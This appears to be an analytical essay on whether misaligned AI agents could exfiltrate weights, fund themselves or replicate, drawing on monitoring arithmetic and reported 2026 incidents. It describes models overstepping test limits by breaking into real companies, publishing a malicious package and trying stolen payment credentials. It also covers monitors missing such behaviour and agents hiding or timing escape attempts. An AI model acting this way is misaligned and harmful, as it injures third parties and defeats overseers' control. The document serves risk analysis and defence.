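Suppose instead that an agent wants to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, off its developer's computers. It has only one target, half a copy is of little use, and the developer is watching.

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and a one in 100 chance of getting the agent shut down, the agent has a 9% chance of succeeding before it is shut down, even with unlimited attempts. If it were ten times as hard to detect, that chance would rise to 50%. For a plan that relies on rare successes, a developer learns more from how often and how quickly its monitors catch attempts than from how often attempts fail.

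Developers can also keep a record of nearly everything their agents do, an advantage that banks and police usually lack. After finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of past runs for similar cases. One failed attempt can therefore lead developers to many earlier ones that nobody noticed.

But the same search shows how late detection can be. It followed the discovery in August 2026 of a break-in from January. An investigation seven months later can help prevent the next attempt, but it comes too late to stop an agent that needed only a weekend to finish.

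### A month-long plan

Some plans, such as setting up a business and keeping it running, work only if a long series of steps all go right. Checkpoints can greatly reduce the work this takes, provided the agent can tell which steps it got right.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed at a 20-hour task about 60% of the time. Suppose it splits a 160-hour plan into eight 20-hour parts and retries each part until its own check passes. If the check never rejects good work but accepts 10% of bad work, the chance that all eight accepted parts are sound is about 60%. If the check accepts half of the bad work, the chance is about 10%. With no check, it is about 1.6%.

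An agent can often check software by running tests, but it is harder to check whether a business plan is sensible or a human accomplice is trustworthy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests concern research judgment, but an agent would probably need similar judgment to plan a month ahead.

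### Four conditions for a dangerous agent

An economic analysis of AI agents from February 2026 starts with the question of who pays. A dangerous agent needs computing, computing costs money, and the people who pay usually want something specific in return. On this argument, an agent could pose the gravest risks only if four conditions held together:

- It can do work that would take a person several weeks.
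- It has enough freedom to do that work without frequent checks.
- Human checking is weak or absent.
- It acts beyond what its operator intended, by deceiving the operator, by supporting itself, or because the operator is reckless.

The argument about freedom is the most persuasive, because paying customers have a financial reason to add checkpoints. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon, and a person reviews each attempt in a fifth of the time the task would take. Completing an 80-hour task in one piece then costs about $11,700 per success. Splitting it into eight parts and reviewing each one costs about $5,000, and the agent never does more than ten hours' worth of work between checks.

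Cheaper computing weakens that incentive. If each of the agent's actions costs 5 cents, an attempt at a ten-hour task costs $40 to run and $300 to review. A company might check only the final result and retry if it is wrong. It could then miss what the agent did along the way, such as changing files or contacting outside systems.

The analysis also simulates companies that skip human review. They make more money on each job at first, but some customers who receive bad work leave. If a customer has a 10% chance of leaving after any month with a detected failure, a company that pays for review moves ahead in total profit after about 15 months. These rates do not come from data on real customers. A company that uses agents for its own work, as an AI developer does internally, has no outside customers to lose.

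The reviewer may also be another AI. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the model's 2026 break-ins. The monitors would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. An operator can therefore pay for checks on every run and still have one that misses some misbehaviour.

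The condition about weeks of work may be too strict for harm short of a catastrophe. In Anthropic's incidents, an agent broke into a real company without being left to run for a month. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, though these are hours of the agent's own time and can't be compared directly with a time horizon.

### An agent that earns its own living

The February analysis examines whether an agent could support itself, using a hypothetical pair of AIs that sell freelance work. One does the jobs and the other checks them before delivery. With a 40-hour horizon, which the analysis forecast for November 2027, the pair takes on 40-hour jobs at $6,000 each, the amount a human would charge at $150 an hour.

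Half of the worker's attempts succeed. The checker would catch 90% of the failures if its mistakes were unrelated to the worker's, but the analysis assumes considerable overlap and a catch rate of 45%. Just under two-thirds of the delivered jobs are then sound. Each delivery costs about $1,000, and the worker and checker together make between $2 million and $3 million a year.

An agent without a checker still makes about nine-tenths as much as an agent with one. As with spam, each attempt costs so little relative to the price of a success that the agent can afford to deliver many failures.

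The $6,000 price is the doubtful assumption, because one attempt at a 40-hour job costs about $700 in computing, and a customer who could rent the same model would have little reason to pay an unknown seller so much more. If customers refused to pay for any faulty work, the pair would lose money once the price fell below about $1,550. That is far below $6,000, but competition between sellers of the same AI labour could quickly push the price down to that level.

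The pair also has to satisfy real customers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some freelance customers would accept less, but a 50% success rate on METR's tasks doesn't mean customers would accept half the work.

Once established, the pair could survive almost any plausible rise in computing prices, according to the analysis. But it rents its model from an AI company, which could close its account. Running an open model on its own machines would reduce that risk, though the pair would have to do without the best commercial models.

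### Ten tries at getting started

The pair has to set up a business before it can earn anything, with a website, a way to receive payments and some customers. The analysis treats this as a single 160-hour plan. With a 40-hour horizon and a failure rate that falls during the task, the plan works about 16% of the time, so ten tries give an 83% chance of at least one success.

That 83% assumes the tries are independent. If the agent always succeeded at 16% of such plans and always failed at the rest, ten tries at the same plan would still have a 16% chance of succeeding at least once. If half of the plans were impossible for it and it succeeded at the rest 32% of the time, the chance would be 49%.

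METR's data suggest that retrying helps on some tasks but not others. Among tasks close in length to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent could improve its chances by trying a different business each time or by learning from what went wrong. But a new website won't help if no payment company will open an account for the agent.

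Each try would also cost about $2,800 at 22 cents an action, the price the analysis uses for early 2026. The average start-up would take about six tries and $17,500. The pair has no income at this stage, so either a careless operator would have to pay or the agent would have to steal.

The agent's failures may also attract attention. If each try had a 25% chance of getting the agent discovered and permanently shut down, its chance of ever getting started would be 39%, however many tries it planned. The 83% is therefore best read as the result when failure is free, harmless and unrelated to the next try. Those conditions fit a spam campaign better than a business run by an agent in hiding.

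Many separate agents would have better odds than one. If 1,000 agents in different places each tried a different plan, and each had a 1% chance of success, about ten would probably succeed. Shutting down one wouldn't necessarily stop the others. This arithmetic is unreliable for ten tries by one agent, but it may be a fair guide for a whole population.

### Agents are ahead of the forecast

The February analysis projected that time horizons would double every seven months, from five hours in February 2026 to 10 hours in September. At that rate, they would have reached about 12 hours in November. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month, which the projection would not have reached until about July 2027.

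The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far off the forecast was. The five hours came from METR's older tasks, which can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, while the 27 hours came from newer and harder ones. The starting point was also very uncertain, as METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. METR had revised its tasks in January and was already working on measuring longer horizons (METR, 2026).

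With a 27-hour horizon, each start-up attempt has a 9% chance of success under the analysis's own formula, and ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success. The chance for ten attempts would be 15% under a constant failure rate, and 79% under the curve that METR uses, with the slope that fitted an earlier model. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 40 hours in January 2027, ten months ahead of the forecast.

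Agents may do far worse on messier work. Naam extrapolates METR's results to a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal research, which would put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Under the formula in the February analysis, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would have less than a one in ten billion chance of completing a 160-hour plan in one go. The formula can't be trusted that far beyond its data, but the gap between 9% and practically zero comes entirely from which kind of work the plan resembles. Starting a business is probably closer to the messy kind.

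### Is unreliability a brake?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that poor reliability will hold back the use of agents unless developers work on it directly. They think that when an agent works alone and mistakes are serious, unpredictable errors would stop mattering only at success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach such rates.

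A company deciding whether to deploy agents needs high reliability because it pays for their failures. A misaligned agent that needs only one success, and leaves others to deal with its failures, could settle for far less. Unreliability would still limit misaligned agents indirectly, because if companies give fewer agents unsupervised access to money and important systems, a misaligned agent has fewer chances to act.

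Unreliability can also directly hinder an agent that has to stay hidden. Suppose its plan takes 1,000 actions, any of which could give it away. If it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of finishing undetected. At 99.99%, it has a 90% chance. An agent in hiding may therefore need to be as reliable as a power station, even if it can get by with nearly all its frauds failing.

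Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were especially bad at recognizing when they were wrong. On one of their two test sets, most models did no better than chance at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. An agent like that would struggle to choose the right moment to act, or to pick out the one attempt in 100 that worked. This matters less for theft, where the arrival of money shows that an attempt succeeded.

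They also say why they could be wrong. Their measures involve some judgment, very high accuracy might make reliability unimportant, and reliability could still be improving quickly even if it improves more slowly than capability. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

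In 2024, METR researchers looked for obstacles to rogue replication and found none they considered decisive. They estimated that rogue agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers. They also thought competent agents could probably hide most of their computing from the authorities.

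The estimate shows how much computing the proceeds of crime could buy, but the 5% is an assumption. To get that 5%, agents would have to compete with established gangs and with criminals using the same AI under human direction. Fraud might well cover the cost of running a few agents but not millions of copies, because each new copy would compete for the same victims.

METR gave more weight to reliability in its later assessments, but these are compatible with the 2024 work, which was about what competent agents could do. The dispute is mostly about how soon agents will be competent enough, and METR's newer horizons are a reason to expect this sooner than the February analysis implied.

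### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic checked its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that included a fourth incident. All four happened in security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Over seven runs, four models gained access to other organisations' real systems.

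In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

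The model was trying to finish one exercise and used whatever worked. It wasn't running a campaign, although getting one useful result from 15 installations looks a little like a mass attack. Lack of money was an obstacle in this run, but it didn't stop the model, which found a way to proceed without paying.

Anthropic repeatedly found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to complete the task. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that it wasn't, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, but became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

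The investigation found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can break into real organisations without anyone intending it, but not that an agent has tried to escape, earn money to keep itself running or improve its odds by making thousands of attempts.

An average failure rate can also be misleading. Anthropic's first scan covered roughly 141,000 records and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But most of those runs may never have had a working internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unauthorised actions that affected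 real people and organisations.

When Anthropic recreated features of the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Behaviour that is very rare overall can be common in a particular situation, and a developer that runs hundreds of millions of tasks will sometimes create that situation by accident. Finding such situations may be more useful to the developer than counting failures. Anthropic said it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

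### When an agent doesn't count the cost

Spammers want a profit, so one who keeps losing money will eventually stop. The break-even rule predicts when. A misaligned agent might value a single success so highly that it would keep trying even if almost every attempt failed.

Suppose an attempt costs $2,800 and the agent would trade $1 billion for one success. It would then break even at a success rate of about one in 360,000, but its budget limits how many attempts it can make. With $1 million, it can make 357 attempts, and if one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, it has about a 3.5% chance of at least one success. No business would spend $1 million that way, but an agent that cares only about succeeding might, especially if the money belongs to somebody else.

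Penalties may also affect an AI agent differently from a thief, who weighs the loot against the risk of prison. An agent can't go to prison, and being shut down might matter enormously to it or not at all, depending on what it wants. Defences that rely on making crime unprofitable are therefore less dependable against an agent than those that prevent success or end the attempts.

An agent that values success highly could also make very few attempts. If it expected one detected failure to end its chances, and expected to become more capable, it might do nothing until its odds were good. Under the February analysis's formula, waiting for the horizon to rise from 27 to 160 hours would improve its chance of completing a 160-hour plan from 9% to 50%. However, a newer model might replace it in the meantime, which would be a reason to hurry. An agent that waited might leave no failures to detect,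 unlike spammers, whose millions of failures reveal them.

Other agents may continue without considering costs, because nothing stops them. The internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents abandoned its attack once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. In the January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems.
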